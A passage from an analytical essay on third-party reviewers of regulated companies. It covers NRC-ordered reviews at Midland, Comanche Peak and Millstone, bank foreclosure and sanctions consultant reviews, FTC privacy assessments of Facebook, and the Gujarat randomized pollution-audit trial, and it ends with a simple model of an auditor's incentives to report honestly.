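- The firm had nine people at the site and planned for as many as 32. Consumers Power could not limit the number.
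- Stone & Webster reported to the NRC every week, followed a communication protocol and discussed its work at a monthly meeting that the public could observe.

At Midland, the NRC set a new kind of end point for the outside review. The reviewers at Diablo Canyon had a set of design checks to complete before each hold point. At Midland, the NRC said it had lost confidence in Consumers Power's ability to carry out its quality program, and that the review would continue until the agency's staff regained it. This condition suits a failure of management better than a fixed list of checks, because a company can complete a list and then slip back. But the NRC did not say how it would measure confidence, so the company could not know what would be enough, and an outsider could not have told whether the NRC had ended the review too soon. Consumers Power abandoned the plant in 1984, so the agency never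 had to decide whether its confidence had been restored.

### Comanche Peak: eight characteristics

In March 1983 NRC staff told Texas Utilities, which was building the Comanche Peak plant southwest of Dallas, that they would need "some form of added assurance" about the plant's design and construction. The staff asked for less than a full design verification because they saw no sign of a major breakdown in quality assurance, according to Texas Utilities' *Applicants' Expected Findings of Fact Regarding Independent Assessment Program* (1984). The company hired Cygna Energy Services, an engineering consultancy, which reported favorably in November.

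The plant's licensing board, a panel of three administrative judges, was not satisfied. In a December 28, 1983 order on quality assurance for the design, the board strongly recommended a new independent review with eight characteristics. The review was not compulsory, but Texas Utilities needed a favorable decision from the board to get its license, so the company had good reason to comply.

| Characteristic | What the board recommended | What it guards against |
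|---|---|---|
| Independence and qualifications | A team with the combined ability to review design problems and no lasting financial ties to the utility | A reviewer who misses errors, or goes easy on them in the hope of more work |
| Organizational independence | No undocumented oral discussion of findings with the utility | Private persuasion |
| Reliability | Coordination among the individual reviewers | Results that depend on who happened to do the check |
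| Sample | One or more segments of important safety systems | A review that stays away from the equipment that matters most |
| Scope | A detailed answer to each of CASE's allegations about hardware design, with the criteria applied, their origin and how the design meets them | General reassurance that skips the awkward cases |
| Documentation and presentation | A written analysis of each possible deficiency, without phrases such as "We have been assured" | Conclusions that depend on the company's word |
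| Review | Comments from all parties at each stage, with full replies from the reviewer | Technical disputes that first come to light in the hearing room |
| Hearing process | 30 days after the final report to file written objections (40 for NRC staff), then time for responses | A schedule too short for anyone to check the calculations |

The second characteristic was the strictest. The board wanted the reviewer to get information only from examining documents or hardware, from written answers to written questions, or from transcribed conferences open to all parties.

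For example, suppose a reviewer telephones a company engineer to say that a pipe support looks overloaded. The engineer explains that a later calculation used a lower load, and the reviewer drops the matter. The explanation may be good, but nobody else can check it, because the concern was never written down and doesn't appear in the final report. The board's rule would still have let the engineer give the same explanation, as long as it was put on the record.

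### The case against Cygna

In February 1984 Texas Utilities proposed to address the board's concerns by rehiring Cygna to extend its earlier review. CASE asked the board to reject Cygna. Several of its arguments drew on testimony that Cygna's staff had given at hearings that month.

CASE's first complaint was that Cygna gave companies advance notice. Cygna had testified that it usually told a company which documents it planned to review, and at Comanche Peak it had given Texas Utilities lists the day before. How much harm this does depends on what the reviewer is testing. Errors in a finished calculation will still be there a day later, unless someone replaces it. But if the reviewer wants to know whether engineers at the site are using current drawings, a day's warning gives the company time to replace the old ones, and the reviewer won't find out that they were in use.

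Cygna would also be judging its own earlier work. Its November report was in dispute before the board, and any serious problem it now found would raise the question of why it had missed similar ones the first time. CASE argued that the firm would be inclined to make its new findings match the old. The board had written that Cygna appeared to have no lasting financial ties to the utility, but CASE thought a second contract, following a very favorable first report, might create such ties.

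The third objection was to the aim of Cygna's review. According to CASE, Cygna's witnesses had testified that they aimed to "prove the adequacy of the design." A reviewer with that aim looks for reasons to accept each item and can stop at the first good one. Texas Utilities had described the objectives more neutrally than the witnesses, who had done the review themselves. Two of the four objectives it listed were to assess the adequacy of the design controls and of a selected system, which allows for a negative answer.

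CASE also said that Cygna had held undocumented conversations with the utility and that the rules on contact took effect only after the review began. It doubted the quality of Cygna's work too. Cygna had promised to supply the calculations behind its answers in the February hearings, but almost two weeks later CASE had received responses to only three questions.

The new plan also had weaknesses. Texas Utilities wanted Cygna to look at piping and pipe supports, because these contained most of the configurations that two engineers, Walsh and Doyle, had criticized on CASE's behalf. This was a sensible way to answer their allegations, but the utility had selected only 16 of them. The review would have revealed little about whether the same causes had produced errors in other systems, and the plan did not provide for a larger sample if Cygna found more problems. The utility allowed two months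 for the whole review.

The board had suggested studying one or more segments of important systems. CASE asked instead for a complete reinspection of the plant, a design verification and an audit of management.

On February 16, before the hearings, Texas Utilities argued that Cygna was fully independent, that the NRC had formally approved the firm and that controls on communication had removed even the appearance of undue influence. It also cited Cygna's experience, including design verifications at two other nuclear plants, and a panel of senior reviewers who had checked every conclusion. Experience and internal checks are relevant to competence, but they do not address the complaints CASE later made to the board about advance notice and about Cygna reviewing its own work.

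### A new protocol but no verdict

On March 22, 1984, the NRC asked both companies to comment on whether Cygna had remained independent enough. Cygna replied on April 10 that it had neither compromised its independence nor broken the protocol, according to a summary in the NRC's *Board Notification 85-044* (1985). Both companies urged the agency to clarify its rules on communication.

The NRC issued a new protocol on May 31 in a letter, *Independent Assessment Program (IAP) Performed by CYGNA* (1984), without deciding whether Cygna had done anything wrong. The protocol was meant for independent reviews in general and treated two kinds of conversation differently.

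To gather information, reviewers could telephone, visit the site or hand over a handwritten request, as long as they documented the exchange promptly. This rule was looser than the board's and more practical, since reviewers often need to ask which drawing is current.

The reviewer normally had to discuss its evaluations or findings by letter or in a meeting that all parties could attend. If it discussed them by telephone, the NRC could join the call, and the reviewer had to send the agency a written summary. The same rules applied to drafts. In a contested licensing case, the plant's opponents also had a right to join the calls and receive the correspondence.

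The company and the opponents could each ask for a meeting, and the reviewer decided whether to hold one. NRC staff who spoke to the reviewer without first telling the other parties had to circulate a summary of the conversation.

Under the protocol, reviewers also had to take care not to change a company's behavior by warning it in advance when they wanted to see how it normally handled its documents. They had to label any fact they had taken from someone else and not verified.

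The protocol left one gap, because it did not apply to financial or administrative talks about the reviewer's contract. The plant's opponents had little need to attend talks about invoices. But a company could also use these talks to discuss a larger contract or complain about the cost of further checks, and that is when it has the most influence over a reviewer it pays.

The protocol did not bind the licensing board, which could set its own terms for the review it had recommended. The NRC told Cygna to follow the board's terms for that review.

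Cygna continued its review. It sent CASE its criteria for reviewing cable tray supports the day after the group asked for them (*Response to CASE request dated April 17, 1984*, 1984). It also logged minor exchanges, such as a man's promise to send a drawing once he had a formal letter of request (*Communications Report*, 1984). In July it delivered another four-volume report.

In January 1985, Cygna sent the NRC a letter, *Status of IAP Conclusions* (1985), listing possible revisions to its published observations and conclusions. It followed a letter about open items connected with the Walsh and Doyle allegations. Cygna's willingness to reopen its conclusions counts against the charge that it would always protect them, but it also supports CASE's complaint that the first review had accepted too much on engineering judgment. Meanwhile, an NRC task force was examining about 500 allegations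 about the plant's construction and had found some of them significant for safety.

The dispute over the plant ended in a settlement in July 1988. CASE withdrew its opposition to the license, and the licensing board was dissolved as a result, according to The Nation's *The Co-opting of CASE* (1989), a hostile account of the deal. In return, CASE's president and its lawyer joined the nine-member committee that oversaw safety at the plant, as The Texas Observer's *Critical Compromise* (1989) reported. They would serve for five years, or until a year after the second reactor entered commercial operation. The critics could now observe the plant from inside, which no protocol had allowed, but the final licensing hearing, where they could have challenged the evidence in public, never took place. The NRC licensed the first reactor in 1990 and the second in 1993.

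### Millstone: a second reviewer for the workplace

Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone, on the Connecticut coast. George Galatis, an engineer, had warned that operators were moving the whole core of hot fuel from Unit 1 into its storage pool in ways the license did not allow. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996. By the end of that month all three reactors were out of service, and the NRC later decided that none could restart without a vote of its commissioners.

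On August 14, 1996, the NRC ordered an Independent Corrective Action Verification Program for each reactor. Northeast Utilities first had to find and correct the places where the plant no longer matched its license and design documents. An outside team would then check whether the company had done this properly. The NRC had to approve both the team and its plan. The team had to report its findings to the company and the agency at the same time, so the company could not see even a draft finding before the agency did.

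Northeast Utilities proposed the reviewers, and in 1997 the NRC approved two engineering firms, Sargent & Lundy for Unit 3 and Parsons Power for Unit 2. The firms examined a sample of safety systems in depth and checked the features the plant would most depend on in an accident. They also tested the company's procedures for making changes to the plant, since a corrected design would not stay correct if those procedures were still faulty. They filed hundreds of discrepancy reports, most of them about calculations, drawings and other documents rather than equipment that could not work as required.

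An NRC review group reported in 1996 that Millstone's managers had for years discouraged dissent and handled employees' safety concerns badly. Such a workplace undermines a company's other safeguards, because corrective actions depend on employees' willingness to report what is wrong. Engineers who compare drawings with pipes can find a fault that the company missed, but they are less likely to discover that an employee knew about it and kept quiet.

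On October 24, 1996, the NRC therefore issued a second order. It required Northeast Utilities to write a plan for resolving employees' concerns and protecting those who raised them from retaliation, and to have an independent organization oversee the plan's implementation. The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, which the NRC approved in 1997. Little Harbor interviewed workers, monitored how managers handled complaints and reported at public meetings. The firm needed different skills from the design reviewers, and employees had to trust it with things they would not tell their managers.

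The commissioners voted to let Unit 3 restart in June 1998 and Unit 2 in April 1999, and both reactors returned to service within weeks of those votes. Northeast Utilities decided in July 1998 to close Unit 1 permanently. Little Harbor's oversight continued after Unit 3 restarted, because the order stayed in force until the company's performance showed that it had corrected the problems that led to the order. A design check can finish before a reactor starts, but oversight of how managers treat complaints may need to last longer, because managers may stop welcoming complaints once they have the regulator's permission to restart. The NRC ended Little Harbor's oversight in March 1999.

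### Choice, contact and restart, 1981–1999

In 1999 the company still proposed and paid the reviewer, as PG&E had in 1981, but the NRC had taken over part of the control that used to come with paying. At Midland it added systems to the sample and prevented the company from limiting the reviewer's staff. At Millstone it approved the firms and their plans under an order that also set how the firms would report.

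The rules on contact changed more. The NRC had no rule on drafts in the fall of 1981. By 1984 it had a general protocol that covered drafts, telephone calls and its own staff, and the Millstone order removed the company's head start. Cygna's record suggests that such rules have limits. A protocol preserves evidence of how a reviewer reached a conclusion, but it cannot make up for a reviewer that accepts engineering judgment where it should have asked for a calculation.

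The test for restart became broader and harder to apply. PG&E had to show that its design met the terms of its license, which reviewers could check by comparing numbers. Northeast Utilities had to show this and also that its employees could report a problem without fear. To judge whether employees could do so, the NRC relied on interviews and on watching how managers behaved over many months.

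## Bank and privacy orders from 2011: reviewers chosen and paid by the company

In September 2010, news emerged that employees of US mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments and carry out foreclosures, had been signing foreclosure documents without checking them. Bank regulators inspected 14 servicers and found critical weaknesses in how they handled foreclosures. In April 2011 the regulators, including the OCC and the Federal Reserve, ordered all 14 to hire consultants to look for borrowers whom the servicers had harmed financially in foreclosures during 2009 and 2010, and to recommend compensation. The Federal Reserve later gave similar orders to two more servicers. The regulators called this process the Independent Foreclosure Review.

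### A review that stopped early

The servicers proposed the consultants, and the regulators checked the consultants' independence and approved their contracts. Seven consulting and accounting firms supplied the review teams for the original 14 servicers, according to *Foreclosure Review* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In May 2012 the OCC dismissed one consultant over concerns about its independence.

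About 4.3 million borrowers were eligible, and by December 2012 the consultants planned to examine more than 800,000 loans. A single file could exceed 2,000 pages and take 50 hours to review in full. Borrowers could also request a review of their own case, and the regulators extended the deadline three times. Requests grew from about 160,000 in April 2012 to more than 510,000 at the end of the year, so the consultants did not know how much work they had.

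By November 2012 the servicers had paid the consultants $1.9 billion and had not compensated any borrowers, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OCC Established Standards for and Provides Oversight of Banks’ Use* (2017). The OCC estimated from the errors found by then that the servicers would owe borrowers about $1.2 billion.

In January 2013 the regulators began to replace the reviews with payments. Fifteen of the 16 servicers eventually agreed to pay $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers and to provide $6 billion in other help, such as easier loan terms. One servicer, OneWest, chose to continue its review. At the servicers that settled first, the consultants had finished about 14% of the planned files, as GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014) reported. Across all servicers, they had found financial harm in 6.5% of the finished files, but the rate varied widely.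 GAO withheld the servicers' names. These are the five reviews that had completed more than a fifth of their files:

| Servicer | Files finished | Finished files with financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| K | 57.3% | 23.9% |
| H | 27.1% | 1.2% |
| J | 26.1% | 3.3% |
| F | 25.9% | 6.3% |
| I | 22.3% | 0.6% |

Borrowers as a group probably did not lose money in the settlement. GAO recalculated what the servicers might have owed under various assumptions, and even the highest error rate in the table produced $3.7 billion, slightly less than the $3.9 billion they paid. But most servicers paid borrowers according to broad categories, such as whether they had been in bankruptcy, without establishing whether each borrower had been harmed. A borrower who had lost a home through a servicer's mistake could receive the same amount as one whose file contained no errors. EverBank had finished its initial review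 and based its payments on the results. It paid $37 million, more than it would have paid in proportion to its share of eligible borrowers.

### Fourteen methods

Servicer K may have treated its borrowers far worse than servicer I, or its consultant may have looked harder. Nobody could tell which, because the consultants had used different methods.

The regulators told the consultants to design samples with a margin of 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, but did not tell them what error rate to expect. The expected rate was zero in eight of the 14 plans, 3% in three and 10% in three. A lower expected rate allows a smaller sample. If 3% of the loans in a category contain errors, a random sample of 100 has only about a 5% chance of containing none. A consultant who expected no errors could therefore check about 100 loans and, if all were clean, conclude with 95% confidence that the error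 rate was below 3%, whereas others checked about 370.

It was odd to assume an error rate of zero in a review that regulators had ordered because the servicers made errors. The assumption wasn't necessarily lenient, though, since a consultant using it would look further after a single error, while another consultant planned to do so only after five. The small samples caused trouble later, when consultants were supposed to work out what the faulty loans had in common, such as a law firm, and then search for others like them. This was difficult because one or two errors in 100 loans reveal little about a shared cause.

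The regulators also had no good way to judge when a consultant had searched enough. GAO suggested using a random sample of all of a servicer's borrowers as a benchmark. If, for example, the sample implied that 40,000 borrowers had suffered harm and the consultant had found 10,000, about 30,000 would remain to be found. Most consultants drew such a sample, but the regulators had not required it or told them to use it as a benchmark.

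The reviews differed in many other ways. One consultant used about 2,600 test questions and another used 16,000. The consultants' law firms interpreted the same state laws differently. Between May 2011 and October 2012 the regulators issued 29 pieces of joint guidance, and consultants said that changes to the guidance forced them to retrain staff and redo files. The regulators met often with the consultants and received weekly reports, but the reports gave file counts without describing the types of error, and the regulators never compared the test questions across reviews.

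Senators doubted that consultants picked by the accused servicers could be independent. The dismissal in 2012 partly supports this doubt, but most of GAO's evidence concerns the regulators' planning and supervision. Even fully independent consultants would have produced results that nobody could compare if they had been given the same instructions.

### The OCC's 2013 guidance

In November 2013, the OCC issued guidance that still let banks propose consultants but gave the agency more control over the contract. The bank must end the contract if the OCC directs it to in writing, and the consultant cannot appeal. If the bank and the consultant cannot resolve a material disagreement, they must bring it to the OCC immediately. The consultant may consider the bank's views but must reach its own conclusions. The OCC must also clear any subcontractors.

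The OCC also accepts in its guidance that in complex cases the few qualified firms may all have worked for the bank. The agency then looks at safeguards, such as barriers between a consultant's teams. It can demand drafts but, unlike the NRC with findings at Millstone, it does not require the consultant to send them to the agency and the bank at the same time. An official who doesn't know that a draft exists may not think to ask for it.

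The Treasury's inspector general later checked five enforcement actions and found that the OCC's offices had generally followed the new procedures. Four of the five had evidence of continuing oversight, such as meetings with the consultant or checks of its working papers. The audit covered the OCC's procedures, so it could not show whether the consultants' conclusions were right.

### New York and the softened reports

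The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks under state law, found that consultants had changed their reports to suit the banks. It brought three cases, all involving banks accused of handling payments for Iran or other countries under US sanctions.

Deloitte's financial advisory firm reviewed transactions at Standard Chartered's New York branch in 2004 and 2005, under an agreement between the bank and its regulators. Deloitte removed an anti-money-laundering recommendation from its final report, mainly because the bank objected, the International Accounting Bulletin reported. It also shared confidential information about its other bank clients with Standard Chartered. DFS found no evidence that Deloitte helped launder money, according to the Associated Press' *NY regulators fault Deloitte’s bank consulting* (2013), but the firm agreed to pay $10 million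 and stop consulting for state-regulated banks for a year.

Strictly speaking, regulators did not order the other two reviews. The banks commissioned them while reporting their own violations, but regulators still relied on the results. Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi chose and paid PwC to count its improper payments. PwC learned that the bank had instructed staff to strip information about sanctioned countries from payment messages. At the bank's request, PwC removed an English translation of those instructions from its report, according to Orrick's *New York Announces Latest Action Against A Bank Consulting Firm* (2014), a law firm's summary of the case. In a draft, PwC had warned that it would have done the review differently if it had known about the instructions earlier. It replaced the warning with a statement that the instructions had not affected the review.

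The Associated Press' *PriceWaterhouseCoopers to pay $25M in bank case* (2014) reported that in August 2014 PwC agreed to pay $25 million and accept a two-year suspension from consulting for new bank clients. The payment roughly equaled what the firm had received for the report plus the cost of the state's investigation. The bank paid $315 million for pressuring PwC, on top of an earlier $250 million penalty for the transactions, according to DW's *Bank of Tokyo Mitsubishi fine* (2014).

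The third case shows in the most detail how a report can become softer. Promontory, a consulting firm, reviewed Standard Chartered's past transactions in 2010 and 2011 and earned $54.5 million from the project. DFS spent two years on its investigation, took testimony from seven current and former employees and read thousands of documents. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Investigation of Promontory Financial Group, LLC* (2015) describes several kinds of change:

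- Wording. A draft said that Promontory was examining whether the bank had processed Iranian payments in a way that might hide information or evade sanctions screening. The final version said it was examining whether the bank had treated those payments differently from others.
- Data. The bank asked Promontory to remove the names of certain branches because US authorities might ask about them. Promontory removed the names and the figures on their payments.
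- Selection. Promontory included a timeline for the bank's Jersey operation, where potential violations had fallen. It left out those for Dubai, where they had risen more than eightfold between 2001 and 2004.

The choice of timelines is the hardest of these to detect, because every number in the published report could be correct. A reader would need to know what the reviewer chose to leave out.

Promontory employees defended some of the edits by testifying that the bank's lawyers wanted to avoid the term "potential violations" because it resembled a legal term used by the Treasury's sanctions office, and that Promontory should not make legal judgments. That concern is reasonable, but Promontory's project plans used the term, and so did the lawyers in a submission to the same office. One analyst had also written that the most important thing was to finish "without jeopardizing our relationship"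 with the bank. At Diablo Canyon, by contrast, the NRC found that the revisions made after PG&E's comments were mostly justified.

DFS did not license consultants, but it controlled access to the confidential supervisory information about banks that they often need. In August 2015 it announced that it intended to deny Promontory access. Later that month Promontory settled for $15 million and agreed to a six-month pause in new work that required the information. It accepted that some of its actions had not met the department's current requirements, according to an article by the Sanctions Association. This control over information gave DFS leverage that the OCC lacked when Stipano complained that it could rarely act against consultants directly.

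The settlements also set conduct rules. Better Markets' *Deloitte Pays New York $10 Million Penalty, Halts Service* (2013) notes that Deloitte had to record every recommendation a bank did not adopt and attend monthly meetings with DFS. PwC had to set up procedures for it and its client banks to send work plans to DFS, and for the banks to consent to independent contact between DFS and PwC. A record of rejected recommendations would have exposed what Deloitte did, but not Promontory's choice of timelines, because nobody had recommended publishing the Dubai timelines.

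DFS has since set criteria for recognizing that a company has satisfied an agreement. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), one is that at least one examination report has confirmed the company's compliance since it signed. A favorable report from the company's own consultant is therefore not enough.

### Skilled persons in Britain

In Britain, the FCA can arrange the same kind of review in two ways. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it can require a firm to appoint a skilled person whom the FCA has nominated or approved. Since 2013 it has also been able to appoint the skilled person itself and charge the firm.

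When the firm appoints the reviewer, it signs the contract, and the reviewer's main contractual duty is to the firm. Under the FCA's rules, the contract must require the reviewer to cooperate with the FCA and allow the reviewer to give it information despite any duty of confidentiality. The FCA can enforce these terms itself. The report normally reaches the FCA through the firm, which can comment on it first. When the FCA appoints the reviewer, the reviewer contracts with the FCA and owes its duty to the FCA.

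The FCA could therefore end the firm's role as client in every review, but it still leaves most appointments to the firms.

In 2014 the FCA commissioned Promontory's British arm to examine how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated small businesses in financial difficulty, and its report found widespread inappropriate treatment. The company that had softened reports for Standard Chartered could therefore write a damaging one when a regulator was its client. The comparison is loose, because different people did the work and New York was already investigating Promontory by then.

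### Facebook's privacy assessments

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law and opened an inquiry into AI developers in 2026, has used outside reviewers for much longer periods. It accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then making it public. The FTC's final order, in August 2012, required the company to run a privacy program and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, PwC, but an FTC official had to approve the choice.

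PwC's assessment for the two years to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively enough. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed data about Facebook users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The press exposed the transfer in 2018, and the data turned out to cover tens of millions of people.

Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer, argued that year that people had mistaken the FTC's assessments for audits. In an assessment, the company's managers could write a description of their own privacy program, and the assessor would give an opinion based on it. If managers stated that the company reviews apps before giving them access to users' data, an assessor could find a written policy requiring the review, hear from an employee that staff follow it, and report that the control works. To learn whether the control protected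 anyone, the assessor would have to check what data a sample of apps had obtained.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order, which took effect in April 2020. The order changed the assessments in several ways:

- Selection and removal. Facebook still proposes and pays the assessor, but the FTC can remove the assessor as well as approve the choice.
- Evidence. The assessor has to gather facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely primarily on managers' assertions. The report has to identify the evidence and explain why it is sufficient.
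- Reporting. The assessor has to identify gaps and weaknesses in the program and report every quarter to a committee of independent directors.
- Honesty. Facebook may not misrepresent facts to the assessor.

In May 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses broad enough to pose substantial risks to the public. The company, by then called Meta, rejected the FTC's wider accusations that it had broken the order. Meta was still paying for the review, so payment alone had not prevented criticism. But the assessor and the privacy program had changed along with the rules, so the new evidence requirements may not fully explain the criticism.

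Neither order included a hold point. PG&E could not load fuel until the NRC accepted the review's results, whereas Facebook could keep operating and collecting data whatever its assessor found. A weak assessment therefore caused Facebook no delay, and the company could cite the favorable conclusion for years.

### Does company payment deliver what its defenders promise?

Defenders of company-paid review say it is fast, draws on expertise and saves public money. Stipano told the Senate in 2013 that the OCC's use of consultants had generally worked well, according to a summary of the hearing by FindKnowDo. The Federal Reserve's witness said his agency did not often require consultants.

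Whether consultants are faster than a government agency depends on the task. They can hire staff more quickly, and no agency had enough spare examiners to read 800,000 loan files. But after about 20 months the foreclosure consultants had completed only a small part of the work, and the OCC expected the rest to take at least another one or two years. Their instructions kept changing, and adding staff could not make up for the delays this caused.

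The consultants had expertise, but they did not always use the best available. Those GAO interviewed relied on their own specialists to interpret the federal loan modification program and did not consult the Treasury officials who had designed it. At Facebook, PwC knew how to test a control, but the 2012 order did not require it to show what it had tested.

Taxpayers did not pay the consultants' fees. But the servicers had little chance to control those fees, which grew with each change in the rules, and harmed borrowers waited for their money. The public also paid for investigations into how some of the reports were produced, including DFS's two-year investigation of Promontory's reports.

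Another argument is that a consulting firm depends on its reputation and will not risk it for one client. Compass Lexecon (2015), an economic consultancy that worked for Promontory's lawyers, reported that its expert gave this opinion. Promontory's chief operating officer likewise testified that law firms hired the firm because people saw it as independent. But a softened report damages a firm's reputation only if someone finds out. DFS opened its investigation more than two years after Promontory's main reports, while the analysts who made the changes faced the bank's objections every week.

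These cases offer more support for making the company pay for the review than for letting it choose the reviewer and comment on drafts in private. When the FCA appoints the reviewer directly, the public doesn't pay and the firm isn't the reviewer's client. It is harder to tell from such cases how much choice and payment each matter, because the company usually controlled both. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat took control of both away from some companies, chosen at random.

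## Experiments on who picks and pays the auditor

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered annual environmental audits of the plants most likely to pollute. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

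As safeguards, the court had limited audit firms to three years in a row at the same plant and let the regulator decertify firms that filed inaccurate reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analyzing all the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never made.

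### The Gujarat trial

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their trial covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. By random draw, 240 plants stayed under the old system and 233 moved to a new one with four parts:

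- Assignment. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
- Fixed pay. Auditors received 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
- Back-checks. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Pay for accuracy. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

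Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within its legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, whereas the colleges found that 59% did. Among the auditors' particle readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Auditors seem to have chosen numbers low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Plants knew when the auditors were coming and could have run more cleanly on those days, which might explain part of the gap in how many plants exceeded the limit but would not easily explain why so many readings fell just below it.

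The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. But 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks, so some false reporting continued.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared readings within each firm, those from plants in the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The result is therefore not explained by more honest firms volunteering for the new system.

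About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, gives the reduction as 28%. A few very dirty plants account for part of the reduction, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

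The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because accurate reports changed behavior where plants expected the regulator to act on them. When a plant exceeded a limit by more than ten times, over 70% of the regulator's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities. For plants less than 50% over the limit, the figure was below 10%.

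### Which part of the package worked

The plants in the new system received all its parts together, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. In particular, it cannot separate the effect of who chooses the auditor from the effect of who pays, the question the bank cases left open.

It does offer some clues about the other parts. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants in the old system. But the researchers did not randomize the timing, so something else that changed that January could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks helped. After the colleges rechecked one of an audit firm's clients, the firm reported more accurately at its plants under the old system, perhaps because it realized those plants could be checked too.

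Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform needed the others. If plants can still choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some back-checks. If the regulator assigns auditors but sets the fee too low, the auditors cannot afford to take the samples. Without any checks, an auditor can keep a higher fee and still not do the work. The reasoning is sound, but the trial did not test any of these combinations.

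A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of who picks the auditor. Mayors chose the auditors of their municipal budgets until 2011, when parliament introduced random assignment as part of a larger austerity package. The rest of the package took effect at once, but each municipality switched to random assignment only when its current auditor's term expired, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could therefore compare municipalities that had switched with those that had not yet.

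Vannutelli found that municipalities with randomly assigned auditors ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt. The effect was greatest where auditors had been most at risk of capture by the mayor, as one would expect if independence was the cause. It was also greater where the auditors had more expertise. Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the audit reports, so the results are indirect evidence that auditing became more honest.

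Governments have adopted only part of the Gujarat package. The state began assigning auditors at random for a set fee in January 2015, but as of 2019 officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by the organization that helped fund the trial. The trial had not tested this combination. India's national rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. They bar auditors from having financial ties to the companies they audit or a history of selling them other services. But companies can still hire auditors themselves, and the rules leave fees to later guidelines, according to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

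### What predicts a stricter factory audit

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), the largest study of factory auditors, analyzed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. One large auditing company carried out all of them, mostly for brands checking whether their suppliers followed rules on matters such as child labor, wages and fire safety. The study was not an experiment, but it compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories could not affect the results.

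| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained team member had taken one more of the company's courses | 2% more |
| All-female team, compared with an all-male one | About 5% more |
| Mixed team, compared with an all-male one | 7% more |

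More experienced teams also reported more violations, although each extra year made less difference than the one before. Neither graduate degrees nor unannounced visits had a clear effect.

The average audit found 6.5 violations, so having the factory pay reduced the count by roughly half a violation. The effect is small compared with Gujarat's, perhaps because the factories had less control. The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, and excluding audits in which a factory might have picked its own auditor hardly changed the results. If less control explains the smaller effect, having the company under review pay does limited harm when it does not also choose the auditor.

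This reading is tentative. Nobody went back to the factories to check which violations were real, so a longer list could come from a more careful auditor or a fussier one. The auditing company assigned its teams mainly by language and availability, which makes bias less likely, but the assignment was not random, so something the researchers did not measure could have influenced both who paid and what the auditors found. Short and colleagues call for randomized experiments.

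### A small model of the auditor's choice

A simple model shows how these incentives fit together. Suppose an auditor has found something bad and is deciding whether to report it. A false report carries a risk that a back-check will expose it, and an honest one carries a risk that the client will leave. An auditor who cares only about money reports truthfully when

*chance of a back-check × penalty > chance of losing the client × value of future business.*

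These figures are invented for illustration. The penalty for a false report is $1 million, including the work the auditor would lose after decertification. Future business from the company is worth $500,000 to the auditor. If the company picks the auditor, the auditor has a 50% chance of losing that business after an honest bad report. If the regulator picks, the chance falls to 5%. Some risk remains because the company might have hired the auditor for other work.

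| Who picks the auditor | Chance of a back-check | Expected penalty for a false report | Expected loss from an honest one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 2% | $20,000 | $250,000 | False report |
| Company | 20% | $200,000 | $250,000 | False report |
| Regulator | 2% | $20,000 | $25,000 | False report |
| Regulator | 20% | $200,000 | $25,000 | Honest report |

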